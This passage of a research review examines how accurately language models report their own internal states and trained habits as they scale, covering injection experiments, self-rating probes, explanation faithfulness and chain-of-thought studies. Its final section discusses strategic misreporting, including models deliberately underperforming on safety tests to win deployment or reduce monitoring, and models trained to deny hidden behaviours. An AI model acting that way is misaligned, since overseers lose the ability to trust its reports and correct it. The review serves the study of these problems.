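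Lindsey tested nine production models, identified by release tier rather than by size, which is not known. The most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, which Lindsey takes as a sign that introspection may improve with general ability. Among the other seven, scores did not follow capability closely, and Lindsey cautions that the trends are complex and sensitive to post-training. Some variants post-trained to avoid refusals detected injections much more often than they raised false alarms, while others often claimed to notice thoughts that had not been injected. None of the pretrained models without post-training identified injections more often than it raised false alarms.

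The ranking also depends on the task. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident, but were more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the vector for that word beforehand. Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed the strongest effect. But when Lindsey told models to think about one word while writing an unrelated sentence, all of them represented the word internally, whatever their capability.

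### Finding the disturbed sentence

Open models have known sizes, but Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that Lindsey's yes-or-no question does not work in a small one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an injection made "yes" more likely when the question was about injected thoughts. It had the same effect when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was about zero. (An appendix to the paper treats these figures as a sign of genuine detection, but equal shifts on both kinds of question point to a general bias towards "yes".)

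They therefore used two tasks in which such a bias cannot help. In one, they give the model five or ten numbered sentences and inject a vector while it processes only one of them, and the model has to say which one. In the other, they inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model has to say which sentence received the stronger injection.

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. At the best layer and strength for each model, all but the 1B model beat chance. The researchers conclude that the ability appears at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally grows with size. The table gives the Llama results for finding the right sentence, with the last two columns averaged over all layers and strengths tried.

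| Llama model | Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | Average, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Average after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The steep rise comes from comparing each model's best setting. Deeper models had more layers to try, which gave them more chances of a high best score. On average, the 8B model was barely better than the 3B, and in the strength comparison all three models averaged below the 50% expected from guessing. But the averages aren't a fair comparison either, because the researchers used the same vector lengths in every model, and a length that has a strong effect in one model may have a weak effect in another. The safest conclusion is that some setting works for the 3B and 8B models and that none of those tried works for the 1B model.

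Training removed even that limit. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned each model to name the disturbed sentence, using examples made from its own altered forward passes. This reversed the ranking by average score and put the 1B model far ahead. In the strength comparison, which was not part of the training, the 1B model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, still about chance, but its score at its best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%. A billion parameters are evidently enough for this kind of detection, and untrained small models fail for some reason other than size.

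Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task stricter by allowing the answer "none". They injected a vector at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and read the answer from the model's first output token. Qwen3 4B named the right position in 54% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 89% of trials without one. The corresponding figures were 44% and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 66% and 88% for Gemma 3 12B. The 4B model beat the 8B model on both measures, but the two come from different families, and the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

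### Noticing without naming

Models detect a disturbance more easily than they identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, and counting only coherent answers, Qwen3 235B detected 53.9% of injections and correctly identified the concept in 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% and correctly identified 12.9%. Neither model gave a false positive in a few dozen control trials.

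When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. When asked to name a word with no concept injected, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Its wrong guesses seem to be default words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They attribute correct names to the ordinary effect of steering, which makes a model talk about the injected concept whether or not it has noticed anything.

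They also used stricter checks than plain factual questions. At one setting where detection was high, an injection led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either statement, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole detection rate, though it probably explains part of it.

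Among vision-language models, too, the larger ones are not consistently better at reporting their internal states. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into six such models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B detected and named the concept in 35% of trials and raised 3 false alarms in 972. When the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the injected concept 3% of the time, so the injection making the word more likely cannot alone explain the result. Qwen3.5 35B, the largest model, named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts (6.0%) than when asked for any word (10.7%). Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of injections, more than either of these larger models, but named only 3.3% of the concepts.

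Gemma's success was also fragile. Its success rate fell from 35% to 3% when a picture of an unrelated object replaced the blank grey image on the screen.

### Signals that the spoken answer hides

All these rates depend on the model's final output, which can differ from what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed an opening exchange, and stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected anything. Any trace of the injection could remain only in the intermediate results the model had stored for that exchange.

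The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone who sampled a hundred answers would almost certainly have seen no effect. But the logit lens showed that, after an injection, the probability of "yes" inside the network approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the 64, then dropped sharply in the last few. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their two models had denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection.

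Prompting made the model more likely to report an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explains how a model could have access to its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% when a concept was injected and only 0.8% when none was. The model's answers also carried some information about which concept was injected. When it had to pick from a numbered list of nine, the mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, but even then the model never identified "cats" or "bread".

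Models' answers are a poor basis for comparing sizes because equally strong internal signals can produce different answers. Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by 4 in two models. The first model rarely claims inner states and starts at −7, so its probability of "yes" rises from 0.1% to 5%. The second starts at −3, so its probability rises from 5% to 73%. The internal evidence is equally strong in both, but an experimenter who counts answers would report detection rates of 5% and 73%. If larger models have had more training in what to say about themselves, their starting points will differ from those of small models for reasons unrelated to what they can detect.

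Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the experiment on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 89% |

Llama is the best of the three without the document and the worst with it. An experimenter who used only one of these prompts could have concluded that the 70B model was far better or far worse than the 32B model, depending on the prompt.

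### How detection works and what post-training does

The last layers may suppress the signal because models learn to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides evidence for this in Gemma 3 27B. It traces detection to two groups of features, which are identifiable patterns of activity inside a network. "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in particular directions. "Gates", in later layers, push the model towards answering "No" by default. When a disturbance activates enough evidence carriers, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "Yes".

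Setting the gates back to their normal level during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from a run with an injection into one without an injection produced false detections up to 25% of the time.

The pretrained version of Gemma barely shows this gating pattern, and it claims to notice an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there is one. To find out which stage of post-training makes the difference, the researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer has released a copy from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's false-alarm rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than its detection rate. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the detection rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-alarm rate. The topic of the answers made little difference, but fine-tuning on the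 better answers alone, without the comparison, left the false-alarm rate above the detection rate.

Post-training also limits detection. Refusals in a model like Gemma depend largely on a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector at a single layer raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. These gains in a model of fixed size are far larger than the 20% success rate that set Opus 4.1 apart from most other Claude models.

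Weak evidence suggests that size also helps. Under the prompts that produced no false alarms, Qwen3 235B detected injections more often than Gemma 3 27B, and a rigid answer format suppressed detection only in Gemma. But the two models come from different developers and differ in post-training, the factor that matters most here, so size may not explain the difference.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

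Singh and colleagues object that "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in this condition as well. When the researchers then had the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations, and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose neither. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the new one.

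Singh and colleagues also criticize a different kind of experiment, in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, show the model labelled examples, and ask it to predict the label of a new sentence. Success at this task may not show access to internal states, because simple classifiers trained on the input alone, before the network had processed it, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues sorted the sentences by a direction in the activations that was unrelated to their meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The results were similar for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

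Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal, causes the report, and does not simply translate into the answer. Their task keeps the text fixed, so the models cannot infer the injection's position from it. When the text contained the concept word and nothing was injected, the models did not reliably pick the word's position.

Zou and colleagues also found that separate parts of the network control whether a model reports a disturbance and where it locates the disturbance. One group of 32 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, affects whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer mostly determine which position it reports. In one test, they gave the first group the activity from an injection at one position and the later heads the activity from an injection at another.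 The models reported the later heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3 to 5%. So the answer is more than a direct readout of the disturbance. But Zou and colleagues did not test prompts that push a model towards a concept, so they have not shown that their models could distinguish the effect of such a prompt from that of an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions, not that models monitor their own states in the stronger sense Singh and colleagues have in mind. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test does not establish introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

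The practical problem for the accuracy of self-reports is specificity. A model that reports an injected thought after reading a manipulative prompt has correctly detected that something is odd but misidentified the cause. Models ranging from 27 to 70 billion parameters made this mistake. Singh and colleagues also point out that, by Lindsey's measure, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially more introspective than the Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with introspection simply increasing with capability.

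### Asking a model to rate how it feels

Safety and welfare assessments usually ask a model to rate the state that the conversation has produced, and rarely inject anything. Martorell and Bianchi tested such ratings in eight models from three families. For each model, they trained probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, replies written in a happy style from replies written in a sad one. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and asked at every turn for a rating from 0 to 9. They left each question and its answer out of the later conversation.

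The researchers read each probe twice, once over the model's last reply before the question and once at the point where it began its answer. The first reading measures the state an assessor wants to know about. Even where this reading had a clear positive link to the model's self-rating, it explained on average only 2.0% of the rating's variance, compared with 13.6% for the second. Over the ten turns, self-ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell.

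Asking a model to rate its internal state changes that state. The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary message at the same point in the conversation. A question about the length of the previous reply, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted it just as much.

The ratings do depend on something internal. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But only 9 of the 32 ratings were more closely linked to their own probe than to the probe for one of the other states. The models' self-ratings were also linked almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

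Within the Llama and Gemma families, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each doubling in size reduced the shift caused by the question by 0.28 standard deviations in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma. Self-ratings also became easier to tell apart from ratings of the user as models grew. These improvements did not make the self-ratings more accurate. Their link to the state before the question did not change with size in either family, and their specificity to the right state did not change in Llama and fell slightly in Gemma.

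The study tested three sizes of Llama and four of Gemma, so it could have detected only a fairly strong trend with model size. All the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected both the ratings and the probes. The probes may also measure the mood a reply expresses and miss some deeper state. Martorell and Bianchi answer that a rating is a poor measure anyway if it doesn't even match the mood of the model's last reply.

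These results are compatible with the injection experiments. Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model answered, so the question could not displace the injected state. Injected states are also much more distinct than the slight changes of mood in an ordinary conversation. A model could pass the injection test and still report little about the states that assessors ask about.

### From a passing state to a stored habit

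An injected vector stands out because it does not fit the rest of the computation. A trained disposition is part of how the model normally computes, so a mechanism that detects anomalies may not detect it. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that no single forward pass contains the rate at which a model shows a habit.

Models of the same size can be good at detecting an internal state but poor at describing their trained dispositions. Qwen3 4B can find an injected vector among ten positions more than half the time. In experiments by Atkinson and colleagues, a Qwen3 model of that size learned random preferences well, but its reports tended to contradict its choices.

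Some fine-tuned habits, though, resemble injections, because they amount to adding a constant vector to the activations. A model might notice such a vector without knowing where it came from. In one prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it could detect this. With the document on introspection, its balanced accuracy was 84%, against 70% when the prompt correctly described an injection. The model was agreeing that it had been fine-tuned when nobody had changed its weights.

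An auditor most needs a description of the habit, which even a correct "yes" would not provide. A model may also be able to report only some of its contents. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses work at Anthropic that found a reportable set of representations within a band of intermediate layers. A preference that takes effect only in later layers, like those in Atkinson and colleagues' unfaithful models, might never enter that set.

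A direct test would take the vector that fine-tuning adds for a habit such as risk-taking and inject it into the original model at several sizes. The experimenter would ask each model whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, how it tends to choose between a gamble and a certain reward. If both answers became accurate at the same size, detection would be a useful sign of self-knowledge about habits. It would not be a useful sign if, as the Qwen3 results suggest, models can notice the vector at much smaller sizes than they need to describe what it makes them do.

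## Priors and confabulation as explanations of inaccurate reports

Priors and confabulation can both make a self-report wrong without deceit. A model that relies on a prior may have correct information about itself but give more weight to its expectations, whereas a model that confabulates has no such information.

The word "confabulation" comes from neuropsychology. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), some patients with brain lesions give fluent, confident and false reasons for what they did, and believe them. Healthy people do something similar. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported that people who explained why they preferred one item to another gave plausible reasons that had not driven the choice.

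A prior determines the content of a report, which may be only a flat denial. In confabulation, a model that lacks the facts makes up a convincing story, which can mislead readers more even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a small and a large model are each wrong about themselves 40% of the time, and readers believe 50% of the small model's false reports but 90% of the large model's. The small model then misleads readers 20% of the time and the large one 36%. Both explanations can be true together, since a model that lacks the facts will probably base its story on its prior.

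### How a larger model could know more and report less

A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a prior could make self-reports worse as models grow. Suppose a model has an unusual trait, and the log-odds that it reports the trait are a simple sum:

log-odds of reporting the trait = prior + evidence

The prior is what the log-odds would be if the model had no information about itself. The evidence is how much the information it has about itself changes those log-odds, and is zero in a model without the trait.

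| Model | Prior | Evidence | Reports the trait when it has it | Reports the trait when it lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 | 1.5 | 62% | 27% |
| Large | −4 | 3 | 27% | 2% |

The large model has twice as much evidence but reports the trait less than half as often. To match the small model's rate of 62%, it would need evidence of 4.5, three times what the small model has. Reporting therefore declines with size only if the prior grows faster than the evidence, which it may not.

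The last column shows how strongly a "yes" indicates that a model has the trait. The large model reports the trait less often than the small model does. But it is about 15 times as likely to say "yes" when it has the trait as when it lacks it, compared with only 2.3 times for the small model.

For an ordinary trait, the prior helps. If the small model's prior is +1, the large model's is +4, and the evidence is unchanged, the small model reports the trait 92% of the time and the large one 99.9%. Average accuracy then depends on which traits researchers test. In this example, the large model would have the higher average only if more than about 83% of the tested traits were ordinary. A benchmark of mostly ordinary traits could therefore show accuracy improving with size while reports of unusual traits got worse.

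If priors explain the inaccuracy, false reports should tend to describe what people expect of a typical assistant, and reports of unusual traits should be the least accurate. If priors also make accuracy fall with model size, both effects should be stronger in larger models.

### Strong priors have made larger models worse at other tasks

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organisers measured scale mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, and the organisers attributed the worsening performance on four of the winning tasks to strong priors.

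In one of these tasks, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, but larger ones were more likely to correct it. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a new definition of a familiar symbol, such as π redefined as 462. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

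The comparison with self-reports is imperfect because the information that the model failed to use in the contest was in the prompt, whereas a trained disposition is in the weights, like the prior. Fine-tuning put the disposition there after pretraining had formed the prior. The contest shows that priors can grow stronger with model size, but not that they outweigh what a model has learned about itself.

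On several of the winning tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. A decline in self-report accuracy across a few small models could reverse in the same way.

### Do false self-reports lean towards the typical assistant?

The direction of the errors generally fits the explanation based on priors. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, where asking about "you" added almost nothing, direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low for using forbidden tools.

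The models predicted less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, so the prior behind their answers seems to be about how an assistant should behave rather than how assistants do behave.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a question format that should reduce the effect of such a prior. They described two situations and asked the model which one would make it more likely to show the behaviour. If the same prior applies to both situations, it cancels out of the comparison and any difference in evidence remains. On the eight evaluations where they used this format, predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports across all nine evaluations. For forbidden tools, the correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.21.

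Models therefore seem to have some information that direct questions don't elicit. But it may not be about themselves, because answers to the ordinary question about AI agents in general scored 0.26 on forbidden tools without any comparison.

The evidence that reports of unusual traits are least accurate in larger models is weaker. A prior that strengthens with model size would produce the common-sense agreement that Atkinson and colleagues saw in larger Qwen3 models before preference training. But the largest model was also the most accurate about its random preferences, and a prior can explain this only if the model's evidence about its own preferences grew faster than the prior. A prior also does not explain the negative faithfulness at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

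Weckauff and colleagues trained six harmful versions of one model. All six began with the same prior, but only three described themselves as misaligned. Something other than the prior must have differed, such as how each kind of training affected the model's description of itself.

In the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, the smallest of the three models understated its harmfulness most after trivia training and repair. The models differed in more than size, but if the understatement came from a prior that grows with size, the larger models should have understated their harmfulness more.

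Tosato and colleagues got steadier and more favourable self-descriptions from larger models. This is the best sign that priors strengthen with size, though it doesn't show that the self-descriptions became less accurate. Priors explain well which way self-reports err, but there is little evidence that they make self-reports worse as models grow.

### Models explaining their own answers

Most of the evidence on confabulation comes from experiments in which a model explains a single answer. Researchers can check such an explanation by changing part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. This is a narrower test than asking about a habit, but researchers have used it long enough to cover many model sizes.

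Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, testing 75 models from 13 families. The open models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the word. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B had to judge whether a text implied that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. At first, it was 99.8% confident that the text left this open. After "greyish" was added to describe a nearby building, it was 93.8% confident that the text implied he was outdoors. Its new explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

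A model could pass a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured how often explanations mentioned inserted words that had changed the answer, and how often they mentioned inserted words that had not. They combined these rates across explanations of several lengths into a single score. The score ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information about which words mattered, to 1. For example, a model that mentioned 60% of the influential words and 20% of the others at every length would score 0.70. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

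This doesn't rule out confabulation. The researchers point out that their questions test common sense, and that a model that answers such questions well probably does so for sensible reasons. If it then invented a sensible reason, that reason would often be correct. Scores could rise with size because larger models make more reasonable decisions, even if they have no better access to the causes of those decisions.

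Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to explain their classifications by editing the text. After classifying a text, for instance as a positive film review, a model had to make the smallest edit that would change its classification. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and recorded whether its answer flipped. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, size and flip rate had a correlation of 0.87. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

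Larger models may simply be better at editing text. Turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one takes skill with language, and the edited review would change almost any competent reader's verdict. Having one model edit texts for another would show how much of the trend depends on a model's knowledge of itself.

The study also measured how closely the edits matched the passages that people had marked as important, which gives some idea of how reasonable the explanations would look to a reader. This match also rose with model size (correlation 0.78). Accuracy improved as well, whereas confabulation would be expected to make larger models' explanations look better without making them more accurate.

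When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits matched people's choices better and changed less of the text, but they flipped the models' own answers less often. An explanation can therefore look better while becoming less faithful, though here the difference came from the prompt, not from model size.

### Where the improvement stops

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations by their usefulness to an observer. Five predictor models see another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predict its answer about a slightly different patient. They do this once with the model's explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

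score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37 on 7,000 pairs of questions. Scores rose steadily across the six sizes of Qwen3 and generally rose with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The paper suggests that size helps only up to a modest level of capability.

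An earlier study even found lower scores in more capable models. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in a question, such as the candidates' genders, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then correlated these effects with how often the model's explanations cited each concept. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

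Each task had only 30 questions, so the intervals overlap heavily, and the models are compared by capability, not by known size. One question also shows that a score can fall even when the explanation stays the same. It described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o always cited the men's tasks and almost never their wealth. The tasks affected GPT-3.5's answer (an effect of 0.37) but hardly affected GPT-4o's (0.03), which depended mostly on wealth. GPT-3.5 therefore scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34.

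This example looks like a combination of a prior and confabulation. Both GPT models seem to have a fixed prior about what counts as a respectable reason, and they give that reason whether or not it affected the answer.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model has already settled on its answer, the reasoning may be made up to fit it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies disagree on whether this problem is worse in larger models.

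In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how often reasoning changed the answers of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13B model's answer more often than the 175B model's. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, because their answers depend on it less.

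The measure is closely tied to accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, a 175B model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of questions, however faithful the reasoning was. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning written after a decision can still describe it correctly.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models and found that a habit of choosing one option can also inflate the unfaithfulness score. A weak model that always chooses option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it counts as unfaithful although it has no hidden reasons. After Bentham and colleagues corrected for such habits, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score. They doubt that a measure so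 closely linked to accuracy is a good guide to faithfulness. The correction did not remove the whole trend, since larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful than smaller ones.

A task that models cannot do without writing out the steps gives the opposite result. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model was relying on its written steps, its final answer should follow from the wrong arrangement.

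In Qwen3, this happened 16 to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100% at 14 billion. Only part of this trend is explained by small models often losing track of the letters anyway. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the smallest models followed the change 39 to 44% of the time. Without written steps, no capable model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

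These findings are compatible because larger models rely on written reasoning when a task requires it, but fewer tasks do. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports this with probes that read a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning. On exam questions, the probes generally found the answer earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, though results for the 7B, 14B and 32B versions were similar. After-the-fact reasoning is therefore most likely on questions that are easy for the model. Questions about its own habits may be similar, because the model can answer them fluently without working anything out.

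A model's reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out other things that affected it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this by giving 12 reasoning models 498 questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Model size explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07).

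That figure depends on the measure of size. Several of the models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, and Young counted only the parameters in use. By that count, GPT-OSS 120B is a 5-billion-parameter model. Recalculating from the published figures with total parameters, for the 11 models whose totals are public, gives an R² of about 0.55. The study is therefore not good evidence of a flat trend, but it isn't clean evidence that size helps either, because the models also differ in training.

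Failing to mention a hint is also not always confabulation. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. When a model had already mentioned the hint in its reasoning, lack of access cannot explain why its answer left the hint out, though some answers may have omitted it because they were short.

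### Are larger models' false reports more convincing?

Under the confabulation explanation, scale makes the problem worse only if models' false accounts of their reasons become more convincing as models grow. The nearest measurement is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which counts how often all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation and calls such explanations highly misleading.

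| Family | Smaller or lower-tier model | Highly misleading | Larger or higher-tier model | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 15.1% | 32B | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9% | 27B | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 8.4% | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8% | Opus | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8% | Pro | 7.8% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

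In the two open families, the rate roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest. But it depends on both how often explanations are false and how convincing the false ones are. If, for example, 40% of the explanations from Qwen3 0.6B and 15% of those from the 32B model were false, the share of false explanations that fooled every predictor would have risen from 38% to 49%. The true shares of false explanations are unknown, so the table cannot show whether false explanations become more or less convincing with model size. The predictors were also language models, which may not find the same explanations convincing as people do.

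A model that often makes an error can still explain it persuasively. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to pick out the answer that a teenager had written, and then explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, but it was also the model most affected by the bias. A reader might reasonably take such candour as a sign of better judgement, though the study did not measure readers' reactions. It also did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

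Researchers can measure how explanations affect people. In the human part of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), models' explanations made participants more confident and more accurate in predicting what the model would do. If larger models' false explanations raised confidence more than smaller models' did, while making predictions less accurate, that would be direct evidence for the confabulation explanation.

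No study appears to have measured how convincing people find false self-reports from models of different sizes. The central claim of the confabulation explanation, that larger models mislead observers more even when they are no less accurate, is therefore untested.

### An experiment to separate the two

In the toy calculation, a prior makes reports inaccurate by outweighing the model's evidence, whereas a model that purely confabulates has no evidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fine-tuning several sizes of one model family to have an unusual trait, keeping a copy of each without the fine-tuning, and asking both versions whether they have the trait. Subtracting the original version's log-odds of saying yes from the fine-tuned version's removes the prior and leaves the evidence. In the toy example, this gives 1.5 for the small model and 3 for the large one, although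 the large model reports the trait less often. Under pure confabulation, the difference would be close to zero at every size.

The researchers could then change the prior by adding a document to the prompt stating that many AI assistants have the trait. If this moved the large model's prior from −4 to −1.5, the trained copy would report the trait 82% of the time and the untrained copy 18%. A confabulating model would also say yes more often, but its trained and untrained copies would do so at the same rate.

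The comparison should cover everything in the reports, not just whether they name the trait. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a cause missing from an explanation may still have influenced what the explanation says. Finding out whether it did would require intervening inside the model, for instance by switching off the trait's adapter only while the model writes its report.

A second part of the experiment would test how false reports affect readers. People who don't know a model's size would read only its false reports, predict its choices, and state how confident they are. The reports should be similar in length, since detail alone may persuade readers. If larger models' false reports made readers more confident and more often wrong, while the difference between trained and untrained copies stayed near zero, confabulation would be the better explanation. If that difference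 grew with size and the false reports kept describing the same ideal assistant, the results would favor the prior as the explanation.

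## Strategic misreporting as an explanation

A larger model might know more about itself and still give false answers because those answers serve a goal. If such strategic misreporting became more common as models got larger, self-reports could stay as inaccurate as before, or get worse, even as self-knowledge improved.

### What the explanation requires

To misreport its dispositions strategically, a model needs information about them, a reason to hide it, and some way to tell when hiding it would help. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes a possible reason from Anthropic's 2026 risk report. A model might deliberately do badly on a safety test to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A false self-report could serve the same purposes.

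A model that can misreport may still answer truthfully, even when it recognises a safety test and knows which answer would pass. Some false denials also involve no strategy. AuditBench trained its models to deny their hidden behaviours, so their denials may only reflect that training. A strategic model's answers should depend on their consequences, and it should answer more honestly when the truth would not disadvantage it.

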